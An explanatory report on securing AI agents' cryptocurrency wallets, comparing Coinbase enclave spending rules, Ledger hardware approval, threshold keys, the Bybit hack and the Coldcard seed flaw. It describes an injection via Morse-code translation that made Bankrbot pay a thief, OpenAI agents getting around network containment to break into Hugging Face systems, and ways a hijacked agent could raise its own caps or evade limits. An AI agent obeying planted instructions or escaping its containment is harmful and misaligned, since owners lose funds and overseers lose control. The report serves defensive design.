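Separating instructions from data inside Grok would probably not have stopped the theft. By the usual account, Grok only translated the Morse code message, as the user had asked, and Bankrbot then treated the translation as an order. The separation therefore had to happen at Bankr, where the block lost in the company's rewrite had been a crude version of it.

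Information-flow control has a similar problem. Even if xAI had labelled the translation as a stranger's words, Bankr, a different company, would have had to receive that label with the public post. Without a shared standard for such labels, Bankr's only safe choice was to assume that anything Grok posted might come from a stranger.

Restricting the wallet would have been simpler. Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and lists of permitted recipients, and the company pointed owners to several optional controls after the theft. One limits which internet addresses can use an API key, the credential that lets other software send requests to Bankr. It would not have helped, because this order arrived through X. Another setting disables orders from X replies and would have blocked the theft, but someone has to turn it on. According to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.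 When a service creates a wallet without being asked, the wallet needs safe settings from the start.

A serious objection to this approach is that a capable agent may find a way around its containment. The paper discusses a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents used a shared software-download service to get around network restrictions and break into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In its account, the containment had a gap, because nobody had adequately restricted the requests the service made on the agents' behalf. That is a fair diagnosis, but the case also shows how hard it is to find every route in a large system. A payment system is easier to guard, because the final check can be placed immediately before the signer.

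The AIXBT attack shows why that check must be kept off the agent's dashboard. If the intruder could have edited the recipient list there, he would have added his own address before queuing the messages. Anyone who takes over the agent's ordinary controls must not be able to change the rules, whether they are spending caps inside an enclave or a requirement that a person approve payments on a separate device.

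## Coinbase Agentic Wallets: spending rules checked inside an enclave

On February 11, 2026, Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, launched a wallet that an AI agent can spend from without holding the key, which stays in Coinbase's own infrastructure. The owner sets one cap on each payment and another on each session, as Reppel and Nickerson (2026) explain in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. Agents cannot change these caps, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. A hijacked agent can therefore waste the money the caps allow but should not be able to empty the wallet. How well the caps protect the owner depends on which spending counts toward them and who can raise them.

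### One payment through the enclave

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $150 in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Somebody first signs in to the wallet with an email address and a six-digit code Coinbase sends to it. The agent then runs a short command specifying the amount and the recipient.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the most detailed account of what happens next, though it describes Coinbase's Server Wallets, a product for developers on the same platform. Instead of an email code, a developer's software signs in with a Wallet Secret, a private key that can sign requests to Coinbase but not blockchain payments. Coinbase's ordinary servers check the request and pass it to an enclave over a local connection.

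Inside the enclave, a program called the Secure Signer checks the developer's signature on the request and confirms that the policy engine has compared the payment with the owner's rules. It then needs the wallet's private key. The enclave has no disk to store the key on, so Coinbase keeps an encrypted copy in a database. To decrypt it, the enclave sends AWS's key service, KMS, an attestation containing a hash of the enclave's code. KMS helps decrypt the key only if the hash matches one that Coinbase has approved.

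The Secure Signer decrypts the key, signs the payment and returns the signature, typically in under 200 milliseconds. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the company screens every transfer against US sanctions lists before submitting it. The blockchain then checks the signature and moves the money.

It is less clear where the policy engine runs. AWS's description states only that the Secure Signer makes sure the rules have been evaluated, which could mean that another server evaluates them and reports the result. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* states that the enclave enforces them. The location matters because an intruder who took over Coinbase's ordinary servers could make an engine running there approve anything, though they would still need a request signed with the developer's secret.

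Other companies use much the same design. *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), from the maker of the popular personal wallet MetaMask, describes a system that gives the agent a key for making requests and keeps the encrypted account key in an outside database. The enclave checks the rules before signing. MetaMask warns that if an attacker controls a program that can request signatures, an enclave without a policy engine to enforce rules is no safer than letting the program hold the key.

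Turnkey (2025), which runs signing services for other businesses, divides the work among several enclaves. One extracts the recipient and amount from the unsigned transaction. Another checks them against the rules and signs its decision. The signing enclave acts only on a decision with a valid signature.

Turnkey also guards against tampering with the rules. It stores them in an ordinary database, where an administrator could edit them or restore an old version with looser limits. So a separate enclave signs and dates each customer's records, and the other enclaves reject any copy that is altered or out of date.

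### What Nitro isolates

Coinbase and Turnkey both use AWS Nitro Enclaves. A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine with its own memory and processor time, separate from the larger machine that launched it. It has no disk and no direct network connection, and even an administrator of the larger machine cannot log in to it. This isolation protects wallet keys from Coinbase's staff and from anyone who breaks into Coinbase's servers.

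It does not protect them from AWS in the same way. AWS's hypervisor keeps the enclave separate and signs the attestation about its code. Anyone who checks that attestation follows a chain of certificates that ends at Amazon. For Coinbase's wallets, AWS also runs the key service. Coinbase says AWS cannot see what happens inside the enclave, but that is true only if Nitro works as AWS describes. According to AWS, Turnkey treats the rest of AWS's infrastructure as possibly compromised but still has to trust Nitro. Both companies also depend on the security of AWS's buildings, since physical attacks have defeated other enclaves.

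Coinbase's customers also have to trust Coinbase's choice of code. KMS checks that the enclave is running an approved program, but anyone who can change the approved hash could approve a program that leaks keys. AWS's description of the system doesn't specify how many Coinbase employees would have to agree to that change.

Turnkey's procedure is stricter. Several operators each build the enclave software from its source code and compare the result with the attestation from the new enclave. They send the enclave their shares of a master key only if the two match, and it starts work once enough shares have arrived. Turnkey also lets customers inspect attestations, so they can do part of this check themselves.

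### Rules for one payment

Coinbase's developer guide *Policy Engine* describes an engine that checks the owner's rules in order, applies the first one that matches and rejects anything that no rule covers. A rule can limit the value of a payment, its recipient or the blockchain it uses. It can also limit calls to smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. For example, an owner can permit one function of one exchange's contract and restrict the values the agent passes to it.

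The order of the rules can mislead an owner. One of Coinbase's examples first allows payments of up to 1 ether to any address, then payments of up to 2 ether to one particular address. The agent can therefore send 1 ether to a stranger, although an owner who skims the rules might think they restrict it to the particular address.

Spending rules for tokens are easier to get wrong. A USDC payment is a call to the USDC contract, which moves the tokens, so the transaction's recipient is the contract and the transaction usually carries no ether. A rule limiting payments to 1 ether would therefore let through USDC payments of any size. A list of permitted addresses that includes the USDC contract, as one of Coinbase's sample lists does, permits USDC payments to anybody. The owner can fix this by adding a dollar limit and a rule that checks the recipient named in the call.

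Sometimes an agent asks for a signature on a bare hash, which reveals nothing about the payment behind it. Rules that limit the amount or recipient can't work on these requests, so Coinbase tells owners who don't need this kind of signature to block it completely.

### Limits held on the blockchain

Anyone who has the key to an ordinary Ethereum account can control it. A smart-contract account is a program that holds money and can give different keys different powers. Its owner can issue an agent a session key, which works only for certain actions and expires at a set time.

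Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a similar arrangement. The owner signs a permission that names a token and a spender, such as the agent's own account. It also sets an amount per period and, as Base's guide for AI agents shows, start and end times. An owner could allow 200 USDC a day until the end of the month. A contract on the blockchain enforces the limit, so an intruder in Coinbase's servers cannot raise it without the owner's key. The agent cannot make other contract calls from the owner's account. Someone who hijacks the agent can take only what the permission releases before the owner cancels it.

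The owner's key has to be kept outside the accounts the agent can access. According to Coinbase's *Welcome to Wallet API v2*, a single Wallet Secret gives access to all of a developer's accounts. If the agent holds that secret and the owner's key is in the same set of accounts, someone who hijacks the agent could use the owner's key to sign a larger permission.

### How much a hijacker can take in 72 hours

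Suppose a wallet holds $50,000 in USDC, with caps of $200 per payment and $1,000 per calendar day. Somebody hijacks the agent at 6 p.m. on Monday, and the owner notices 72 hours later, at 6 p.m. on Thursday. Because those 72 hours span four calendar dates, the hijacker can take $1,000 on each date, for a total of 20 payments of $200. The loss is $4,000, or 8% of the wallet. If the 72 hours had started at midnight, they would have covered only three dates, and the loss would have been $3,000.

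For a delay of *h* hours, the most a hijacker can take by direct transfer is:

daily cap × (*h* / 24, rounded up, + 1)

or the wallet's balance, if that is smaller. Even a one-hour hijack can cost $2,000 if it spans midnight.

PolicyLayer, which sells spending controls, offers a daily limit that also resets at midnight. Privy, another wallet provider, instead describes a limit on spending over the previous 24 hours. A limit of this kind stops a hijacker from spending two days' allowance within minutes, and it would keep the loss in the example close to $3,000.

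Coinbase's published rules apply to one transaction at a time and don't limit the daily total. If the $200 cap were the only limit, a hijacker could empty the wallet in 250 payments. Agentic Wallets also have a session cap, but it may not help much if a hijacked agent can start another session.

An owner can reduce the loss further with a longer-term cap. Circle, which issues USDC, requires owners who set their own limits to also choose weekly and monthly caps. Its default monthly cap is 100 USDC. A short list of permitted recipients can reduce the loss even more, because it is unlikely to include a thief's address, such as the one used in the Grok theft.

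Caps also protect against mistakes. Turnkey's *Agentic security* describes a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde that misread data and sent a stranger 52,439,000 tokens, worth about $250,000, instead of 52,439. A $200 cap would have blocked the payment, provided it covered that token and used a reasonable price for it.

The $4,000 figure also assumes that the running total is always up to date. Privy's total can be out of date because Privy adds a payment to it only after signing. If a hijacked agent sends 250 requests for $200 at the same moment, the engine might check all of them against a total of zero, and the wallet could lose the whole $50,000. Privy warns developers about this and recommends separate limits on the size of each payment and on how often the agent can request one. A stricter engine would set aside the money for each request before signing.

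### Losses that a transfer cap misses

Many blockchain services collect payment through a token approval, a standing permission to withdraw tokens that a single signature can grant. A hijacked agent can grant the thief's address an unlimited approval. The approval itself moves no money, so a cap that counts only transfers doesn't register it. The thief then uses their own account to withdraw the $50,000 from the wallet. This withdrawal doesn't need a new signature from the wallet, so the policy engine doesn't check it.

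Privy's published example of a 100 USDC daily cap appears to have this weakness. It permits calls to the USDC contract but counts only amounts sent through the contract's transfer function. Privy warns that any call it cannot read as a transfer counts as zero and passes. An approval is such a call, so a developer who copied the example would need another rule to block approvals or limit them to trusted services.

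Providers differ in what their limits count:

| Limit | Period | Does it count token approvals? | Another weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's dollar-value rule | One transaction | It should, because it includes assets the transaction exposes | It has no daily total |
| Circle's caps | Transaction, day, week and month | Yes, at the full amount | They cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token |
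| Privy's example | Previous 24 hours | No | Simultaneous requests can all pass |

Under Circle's method, an unlimited approval exceeds any cap, so the engine rejects it. But Circle doesn't cancel existing approvals, and a service can still use one without going through Circle's checks. An owner who adds caps to an old wallet should therefore cancel its approvals too.

Some approvals don't involve a transaction. Permit2, a widely used contract, lets an owner grant access to tokens by signing a message. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, its 24-hour limit doesn't yet include such signatures.

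A thief can also get around a transfer cap with a bad trade. Suppose the thief creates a worthless token and offers it on an exchange, and the hijacked agent buys $50,000 of it. The cap doesn't stop the purchase because it is a trade rather than a transfer, and the wallet is left with tokens it can't sell.

MetaMask's limit does count trades, at the full value of what leaves the wallet, so good trades use it up too. In MetaMask's example, an agent that swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another token has used $20 of its limit. An agent that trades $10,000 a day needs a limit of at least $10,000, and could lose all of that in one bad trade.

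A rule about price would be a better fit. Coinbase's engine can check the values in a contract call, so an owner could permit a single exchange and require a minimum number of tokens in return. But a fixed minimum soon goes out of date as prices move. If the agent can update it, so can someone who hijacks the agent, so the price has to come from a source other than the agent.

### Splitting a key two-of-three

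Even with perfect rules, an enclave has to decrypt the whole key to sign with it, so a thief who breaks into the enclave can steal the key. A threshold signature avoids this by splitting the key into shares. Suppose the agent's operator, a wallet provider and an outside accountant each hold one share, and any two of them must sign together to spend the money. A thief who copies only the provider's share can't spend it, and if the accountant loses hers, the other two still can.

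A key can be split among several holders using points on a line. If the key is 7, the wallet picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws a line that starts at a height of 7. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of these numbers. The number 13 alone is useless, because a line from any starting height could pass through that point. Anyone with both 10 and 16 can work out the slope and trace the line back to 7. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the holders produce a signature together without any of them calculating the key.

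This protection fails if one party controls two shares. The operator might store its own share and the provider's in the same cloud account, where one stolen password opens both. It also fails if a thief can trick two holders into approving a payment. If the provider and the accountant approve any invoice the agent forwards, the thief only has to deceive the agent. The provider and the accountant need to check the payment against something the agent didn't write, such as the original order.

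Coinbase used to split developers' keys into two shares, one held by Coinbase and one by the developer, and signing required both. In *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, Coinbase now advertises its enclave design as having no shares to manage. MetaMask chose an enclave over threshold signing mainly for speed, because signing took 4 to 5 seconds with five machines holding shares. That delay is a real problem for a trading agent, but a company that pays a few suppliers a day could easily wait.

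Turnkey can instead require two of three people, or both a bot and a person, to approve a request. This stops one rogue user but not somebody who breaks into the signing enclave, which still uses a whole key. Such rules are easy to write incorrectly. Turnkey's own white paper describes a rule requiring "more than 2" approvers as needing two people, when it needs three.

### Who can change the rules or take the key

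The owner of an Agentic Wallet signs in with an emailed code and sets the caps in the wallet's interface. But *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet*, Coinbase's instructions for agents, says that an agent with access to email can sign in by itself. An agent that can read the owner's inbox and control a browser, as OpenClaw can, might therefore be able to open the interface and raise its own caps, unless Coinbase has some further check. Circle warns that an agent with access to the owner's inbox can perform all wallet operations. Circle also confirms changes to the limits by email, so such an agent could confirm them itself.

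For Server Wallets, a developer can give the agent credentials that don't allow it to edit the rules. Editing them requires a separate permission, according to Coinbase's *Policy Engine*. The developer can also edit the rules and replace a lost Wallet Secret through Coinbase's website. A thief who gets into that account may not need the original secret, so Coinbase recommends a second login step.

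Exporting the key is more serious than changing a rule, because whoever has a copy can sign payments without going through the policy engine. Coinbase's security documentation says keys never leave the enclave, but AWS describes an export feature that sends a key to the developer in encrypted form. In MetaMask's 2025 design, the agent's own credential decrypts an exported key. Anyone who stole that credential could request the account key, and only a rule against exports would stop them.

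Requests from Turnkey's root quorum, a group of administrators, bypass the policy engine, so the group can change any rule or export a key. A new account starts with just one administrator, and a developer who gives the agent that person's credentials lets it act without any limits from the policy engine. Turnkey recommends requiring approval from two of three administrators and shows how to require two approvals for an export.

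If the provider goes out of business or suspends the account, an exported key may be the owner's only way to move the money. Coinbase's earlier split-key wallets didn't allow exports, according to the company's *Wallet Types*. Allowing exports but keeping the credentials needed for them away from the agent is safer than banning exports.

The operator of a Coinbase developer wallet can change the spending rules and take the key, so people who deposit money with somebody else's agent would need a design that prevents both. Coinbase cannot read the key if the enclave works as intended, but it supplies the enclave's code and can refuse to sign.

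### When the agent, rules and signer fail together

Separating the agent from the policy engine and the signer helps only if no single failure can defeat all three. A takeover of the owner's inbox could be one such failure. Another is possible if the agent's computer holds both the Wallet Secret and permission to edit the rules, because anyone who takes over the computer can then change the rules before requesting a payment.

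The setup process can create the same problem. Turnkey sells a feature that lets a team ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create a wallet, generate its credentials and write its rules in one go. A planted instruction that reaches the agent during setup could weaken the rules before the wallet holds any money. A person should read the finished rules and remove the setup credentials before the agent starts work.

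Turnkey's separate enclaves limit the damage from a mistake in one program, but they all depend on Nitro, so a flaw in Nitro could expose both the rules and the keys.

In MetaMask's recommended Guard Mode, a payment outside the owner's limits waits for the owner's approval. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, owners who signed in with a QR code get the request on their phone, while those who signed in by email get a link in their inbox. An agent with access to that inbox might be able to approve its own request. Raising the limit also needs approval. Switching to Beast Mode removes the limit, but MetaMask doesn't list the switch among the actions that need approval. If switching takes only a command, a hijacked agent could run it.

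## The Ledger Agent Stack: human approval on a separate device

An agent that can open its owner's inbox can also click approval links sent there. Ledger, a Paris company that makes hardware wallets, puts the approval on a separate device. On July 16, 2026, it launched Ledger Agent Stack, an open-source toolkit that lets an agent read balances and draft transactions but requires a person to confirm the sensitive ones on a Ledger device. The company had opened a preview in June, after a private trial with more than 1,000 agents (Ledger, 2026). The design works only if the person holding the device can tell what they are approving. In February 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer on their own devices, and the exchange lost over $1.4 billion.

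### A payment that waits for a button

The toolkit's program for personal accounts is the Wallet CLI, a command-line tool that Ledger's guide labels experimental. To send 0.1 ether in the guide's example, an agent enters the recipient's address and the amount. The program prints both with the fee, passes the transaction to the Ledger device and waits. The owner reads the transaction on the device's screen and approves or rejects it there. The device returns a signature only if the owner approves, and the program then sends the signed transaction to the blockchain. The agent can check a balance without the device.

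A Ledger has a secure chip, which stores the key and computes signatures, and its own screen and buttons (a touchscreen on some models). The computer can only send it messages. Malware on the computer can request signatures repeatedly, but no message counts as a button press, because the device's own software reads the buttons. That software also draws the screen, so malware that changes what the computer displays cannot change what the Ledger displays. These protections depend on nobody having altered the device. Criminals altered Ledgers that were resold in South-east Asia, and buyers lost an estimated total of over $90 million, according to The Straits Times' *Ledger unveils US$899 smartphone-like device after US$90 million crypto theft*.

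Ledger's guide contains the kind of mismatch an owner should look for. Its sample command swaps 0.1 ether for bitcoin, but the quote printed underneath is for swapping 0.01 bitcoin for ether. This is presumably a documentation error, but an owner who looked only at the command would miss it.

The payments company MoonPay had already connected its own agent software to Ledger devices in March. The agent plans trades across several blockchains, and the user signs each one on a Ledger plugged into the computer. MoonPay (2026) overstates the protection when it claims there is "no risk" that the agent will hallucinate and misuse the funds, because the agent can still propose a bad trade and the user can still approve it. MoonPay doesn't mention any spending limits in the announcement, so the user's judgement may be the only check.

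### Which limits the hardware enforces

The toolkit also includes two programs for companies, the Enterprise CLI and the Enterprise Multisig CLI. Hardware security modules enforce the rules only for the Enterprise CLI. According to Ledger, the Multisig product uses Safe, a set of smart contracts. A contract on the blockchain checks that enough owners have signed. SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) incorrectly reports that hardware security modules enforce the rules for both programs, and Lagonsin's *Ledger launches agent stack for AI payment approvals* (2026) gives the same impression.

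In Ledger Enterprise, administrators can give each account up to four sets of rules for outgoing payments. According to Ledger's *Governance rules and whitelists*, each set names who may start a payment and can also restrict the recipients, set a minimum and maximum amount, and require approvals. A company could let its agent make payments of up to 1 ether without approval and require two people to approve anything larger. Like Coinbase's guide, Ledger's lists no daily spending limit. Ledger's *Keep Your Signing Keys On-Premise Without Giving Up Modern Custody* (2026) mentions "spending limits" enforced in hardware, but this may mean only the maximum for each payment.

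The modules have only a few megabytes of secure memory, so Ledger keeps the rules in an outside database that it treats as untrusted. Like Turnkey, it therefore has to detect old versions of the rules as well as edited ones. Ledger's *Merkle Tree & HSM* (2026) gives the example of an employee removed from a group of approvers who could regain his membership by restoring the group's previous record.

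To prevent this, the module keeps a 32-byte fingerprint of each customer's set of records. Software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which is the fingerprint. When the database supplies a record, it also supplies the neighbouring hashes, and the module uses them to recalculate the fingerprint. An outdated record produces a different result, so the module rejects it. Checking one record among a billion requires only about 30 neighbouring hashes.

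Press reports also overstate the role of people. SiliconANGLE writes that agents cannot move funds without a human signing off on hardware, and The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) contrasts Ledger with wallets that let bots act within set rules. Yet Ledger's *Develop with AI* describes the Enterprise CLI as mainly for agents that both start requests and complete approvals, under the administrators' rules. To approve a request, the agent signs with a private key from the computer's settings. That key can't sign blockchain payments, but anyone who copies both it and the agent's login credentials could approve anything the rules let the agent approve.

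| Tool | Who approves a payment | What enforces limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet CLI | The owner, on a Ledger | Only the owner's decision |
| MoonPay's agent software with a Ledger | The user, on a Ledger | Only the user's decision, as far as MoonPay describes it |
| Enterprise CLI | People or the agent, depending on the rules | Hardware security modules |
| Enterprise Multisig CLI | A set number of owners, on their Ledgers | A smart contract that counts signatures |

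The setup in the Multisig row depends on the company following instructions. Ledger's *Building agent workflows* tells companies to let the agent propose real payments and to have people sign them on Ledger devices. But the program also accepts a seed phrase, and only a warning in the guide discourages a company from giving the agent one that controls real money.

Crypto News Australia's *Ledger Targets AI Agent Risks With Hardware-Based Security and Human Controls* reports that Ledger planned to add sending limits to personal devices in the last quarter of 2026. In July, Ledger's *Stay in control of your keys* still listed agent policies as "coming soon".

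### Bybit: three approvals of the wrong transaction

Bybit kept much of its ether in a Safe wallet that needed signatures from at least three people. On February 21, 2025, its staff began what they thought was a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole 401,347 ether and other tokens. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, while The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) gives $1.5 billion.

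The thieves got in through the Safe website that Bybit's staff used to prepare and sign transactions. The security company Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Lazarus had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the site. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code disappeared from the site two minutes after the theft.

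Rivas and colleagues at the security company NCC Group reconstructed how the code worked. It acted only when the visitor was signing for Bybit's wallet. It saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a different one to the signer's device in its place. After the signer approved, it restored the original details but kept the new signature. The next signer therefore saw the original transaction on the website, and the code made the same switch again. Requiring three signers didn't help because all three relied on the same website.

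A Safe wallet is a small contract that holds the funds and stores the address of a second contract, which contains its operating code. The substitute transaction made the wallet run a function from the thieves' contract as if it were the wallet's own. The thieves had named the function "transfer", like an ordinary token payment, but instead of moving money, it replaced the stored address with the address of their own code. From then on, the wallet ran their code, which let them empty it without knowing a private key.

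What the signers saw on their devices is less certain. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that the website showed the correct address and that he did not check the transaction data on his Ledger. Safeheron, a competing wallet company, says the Ledger displayed only technical parameters of a contract call. Candide, also a wallet company, says in *What Blind Signing Actually Means* that hardware wallets show two hashes for such transactions. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the request on a Trezor, another maker's hardware wallet, but did not examine the signers' devices. The Trezor displayed the fields of the message without explaining their effect.

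Even a careful signer might have missed the warning in those fields. The clearest sign was that the "operation" field had changed from 0 to 1, which meant the wallet would run outside code as its own. But Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

### Blind signing and its remedy

Blind signing means approving a transaction whose effect the device cannot display in readable form. To do it safely, the signer has to decode the transaction on a computer, compare its hash with the one on the device, and repeat the check on a second computer. The security company Trail of Bits calls this an "impossible security burden" in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025). Candide points out that the check is circular if the signer copies the data from a compromised website.

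The remedy is clear signing, which shows the decoded transaction on the device's own screen. A smart contract's developers publish a file, using the open standard ERC-7730, that translates each of the contract's functions into readable fields such as "recipient" and "amount". Ledger explains that for each signature request, the wallet software fetches this file and the device displays the translated transaction. If the contract has no such file, the device falls back to blind signing, according to Ledger's instructions for wallet developers.

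That fallback matters in a case like Bybit's. A file for Safe's contract could have explained the outer transaction, but the harmful instruction inside it called the thieves' own contract, and they had no reason to publish an honest description of that contract. The device might then have shown only raw data, so clear signing would have helped only if the signers had a firm rule against approving anything they couldn't read. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler wallet contract that can only transfer funds. Bybit would not have needed the function the thieves exploited.

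With Ledger's toolkit, an agent drafts the transaction and explains it to the owner, taking the place of Safe's website. If the agent accepts a forged invoice, it may describe the payment as the supplier's monthly bill. The Ledger will display the thief's address correctly, but this helps only if the owner compares it with the supplier's address from a source other than the agent or the invoice.

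### What approval costs

Approving every payment works for an owner who moves large sums a few times a week, but not for an agent that buys data for a cent at a time. At ten seconds per approval, a person would spend 83 minutes a day approving 500 purchases worth $5 in total. The design in *Agent Payments with Ledger* (February 2026) still requires human approval for payments, including x402's pay-per-call purchases.

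Waiting for a person can also defeat the purpose of a trade. One of Ledger's examples is an agent that moves 20% of the owner's USDC into ether if ether falls 10% in a day. The agent can draft the swap immediately, but the owner may be asleep, and the sample quote in the Wallet CLI guide is valid for only 30 seconds. Ledger Agent Intent, a newer part of the toolkit, queues proposals for the owner to review later, which is more convenient, but the price will have moved by then.

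For most agents, it would be better for the owner to approve only rare, large payments on the device. The owner could approve a $100 transfer each week to a small wallet with its own spending caps, like those Coinbase offers. A hijacked agent could then lose the money in the small wallet but couldn't touch the main account without another approval. The owner would still have to read each request, because one press can approve unlimited spending of a token.

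There is little direct evidence on how quickly people tire of approving payments. Trail of Bits describes the effort of checking but doesn't measure how often people skip the check. Zhou skipped it on his device even with a large sum at stake, which suggests that people can be careless without being tired. No people took part in Sambrook and Sovio's tests, so those provide no evidence either.

### Ledger's case against software

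Two Ledger executives argue that software alone cannot secure an agent's money. Ian Rogers, the chief human agency officer, writes in Ledger's *Mapping the Agentic AI Infrastructure Landscape* (2026) that software agents cannot enforce their own limits, but a hardware security module can. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer, says in Alliancy's *Après les cryptoactifs, Ledger veut sécuriser l’action numérique* that AI is making software flaws much cheaper to find, so being "secure enough" no longer protects anyone. Both have a commercial interest in this argument because Ledger sells the hardware alternative. The company says it has sold more than 8 million devices, and The Block reports that it may seek a stock market listing at a value of over $4 billion.

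Rogers is right that an agent shouldn't be able to change its own limits, but Coinbase and Turnkey already check payments in an enclave that the agent cannot alter. Ledger Enterprise does much the same with its modules, and Rogers says that agents should act freely within the rules and need a person only outside them. An enclave can also apply a rule at any hour, whereas human approvers get tired. A rule that allowed only plain transfers would have stopped the Bybit transaction, which people approved using hardware wallets.

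Guillemet's argument also applies to hardware, since a Ledger runs software that may contain flaws. But a separate device has an advantage over an enclave at a cloud company, because the owner can see the payment and refuse it even if the provider's servers are compromised. Dfns, another competitor, concluded after the Bybit theft that none of the proposed fixes, including verification on hardware, was enough on its own.

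Ledger's latest product weakens the separation its staff recommend. In July, Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), also by Rogers, ruled out approving important payments on a phone or laptop that may also run browsers and messaging apps. In October, Ledger (2026) announced the Atom, an $899 device that runs both Android apps and Ledger's own secure system. A chip switches between the two, and Ledger says the design keeps everyday apps from seeing or interfering with approvals. Someone who installs their agent's app on an Atom would depend on that barrier, much as a Coinbase customer depends on an enclave.

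## Coldcard: guessable keys and devices altered before sale

Approval screens and spending rules do not stop a thief who can work out a key from a weakness in how the device created it, or who copies the key while the owner sets up the device. Thieves did both in 2026. In late July, they began emptying bitcoin accounts whose keys came from the Coldcard, a hardware wallet made by the Canadian company Coinkite. In October, Ledger owners in South-east Asia lost money because somebody had hidden extra circuitry in their devices before sale.

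### How Coldcard's seeds became predictable

A hardware wallet first creates a seed, a large random number from which it derives the owner's private keys, and displays it as a phrase of 12 or 24 words. A 12-word phrase should contain 128 bits of randomness, making it as hard to guess as the results of 128 coin flips.

Coldcard's main processor has a circuit for generating random numbers, and Coinkite meant every seed to come from it. In March 2021, the company moved seed generation to a new software library, which got its random numbers by calling a function named rng_get. That function was in MicroPython, the programming system that Coldcard runs on, and not in Coinkite's own code for the circuit. The function used either the circuit or a simple software generator, depending on a setting. Coinkite had set this to zero, thinking that would leave out both, but zero selected the software generator.

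The library included a check that should have caught the mistake, but it tested only whether the setting existed, not whether it was switched on, according to *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by the payments company Block. Reviewers also missed the problem because they confirmed that the finished firmware contained the code for the circuit but did not trace which generator the seeds came from, according to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026).

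A software random number generator calculates a long sequence of numbers from a few starting values, and the same values always give the same sequence. Coldcard's generator took its starting values from the processor's serial number and timers only once, when the device first needed a random number. The firmware then combined the output with that of a second software generator, whose starting values were in the public source code, and hashed the result. Neither step made the seeds harder to reproduce, although they looked random. A health check looked for repeated numbers, but a predictable sequence easily passes that test.

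Coinkite partly reduced the problem by accident. From March 2022, the Mk4 and later models also took 40 bytes from two security chips, but the software hashed them and kept only four bytes (32 bits) of the result.

Whether a seed is weak depends on the firmware that created it, not on when the owner bought the device. Coinkite's *Coldcard Security Advisory* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.0.1 to 4.1.9 on the Mk2 and Mk3, everything before 5.6.0 on the Mk4 and Mk5, and everything before 1.5.0Q on the Q. Coinkite's separate "Edge" releases have their own corrected versions. Block also counts version 4.0.0, released on March 17, 2021, as affected, so owners should treat seeds from that version as weak.

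### How long a search would take

The table shows how long a thief would need to try every possible seed at a hypothetical billion guesses a second. Block did not measure a real speed, which would probably be much lower because the thief must calculate a wallet's addresses for each guess.

| Seed | Unknown bits | Time to try them all at the hypothetical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mk2 or Mk3, if the thief knows the serial number and only one timer varies | About 16 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
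| Mk4, Mk5 or Q, if the thief can reconstruct the software generator's state | At most 32 | About 4 seconds |
| Mk2 or Mk3, by Coinkite's estimate | About 40 | About 18 minutes |
| Mk4, Mk5 or Q, by Coinkite's estimate | About 72 | About 150,000 years |
| A properly random 12-word phrase | 128 | About 10²² years |

The estimate of 72 bits probably overstates how hard the seeds are to guess. Block gets a similar figure, just over 73, but only by assuming that the timers vary independently. In practice they vary together, and a thief could buy a Coldcard and measure their usual values at startup. Owners of later models should therefore replace their seeds as well.

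A thief tests a guessed seed by calculating the addresses it would produce and looking for them on the public ledger. The thief can compare each guess with every funded address at once. They don't need to know who owns a Coldcard or handle one, so keeping a guessable key inside the device doesn't protect it.

### What the thieves took

Galaxy Research traced the thefts on the Bitcoin ledger and revised its total several times. According to its figures, reported in The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a sweep on July 30 took 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70.2 million, from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. The thief had presumably worked out the keys beforehand. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, dates the first thefts to July 29.

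Over the next few days, Galaxy raised its total to 1,367.05 bitcoin, or $88.6 million (Jacobs, 2026, *A Coldcard firmware flaw let hackers drain $70 million in Bitcoin*). On August 3, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in Fortune that four waves of theft had taken about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million. In a post the same day, Galaxy counted only three waves as confirmed, with 1,596 bitcoin stolen from 7,300 addresses (The Block, 2026, *Bitcoin losses from Coldcard hack could swell to $130 million*). The unconfirmed fourth wave could bring the total to 2,055 bitcoin, or about $130 million.

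These totals rely on identifying the thief's transactions by their fees and structure, and Galaxy warns that an owner moving their own coins could produce similar transactions. The Hacker News adds that nobody had publicly reported rebuilding a victim's seed and matching it to an emptied address. But Coinkite, which had good reason to dispute the link, says attackers regenerated keys from its weak seeds and stole the money.

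Coinkite released corrected firmware on July 31. Owners have to create a new seed on the corrected firmware and move their money to it, because an existing seed remains guessable after an update or when copied to another wallet. The same generator also produced passwords and some encryption keys, so owners should replace those too.

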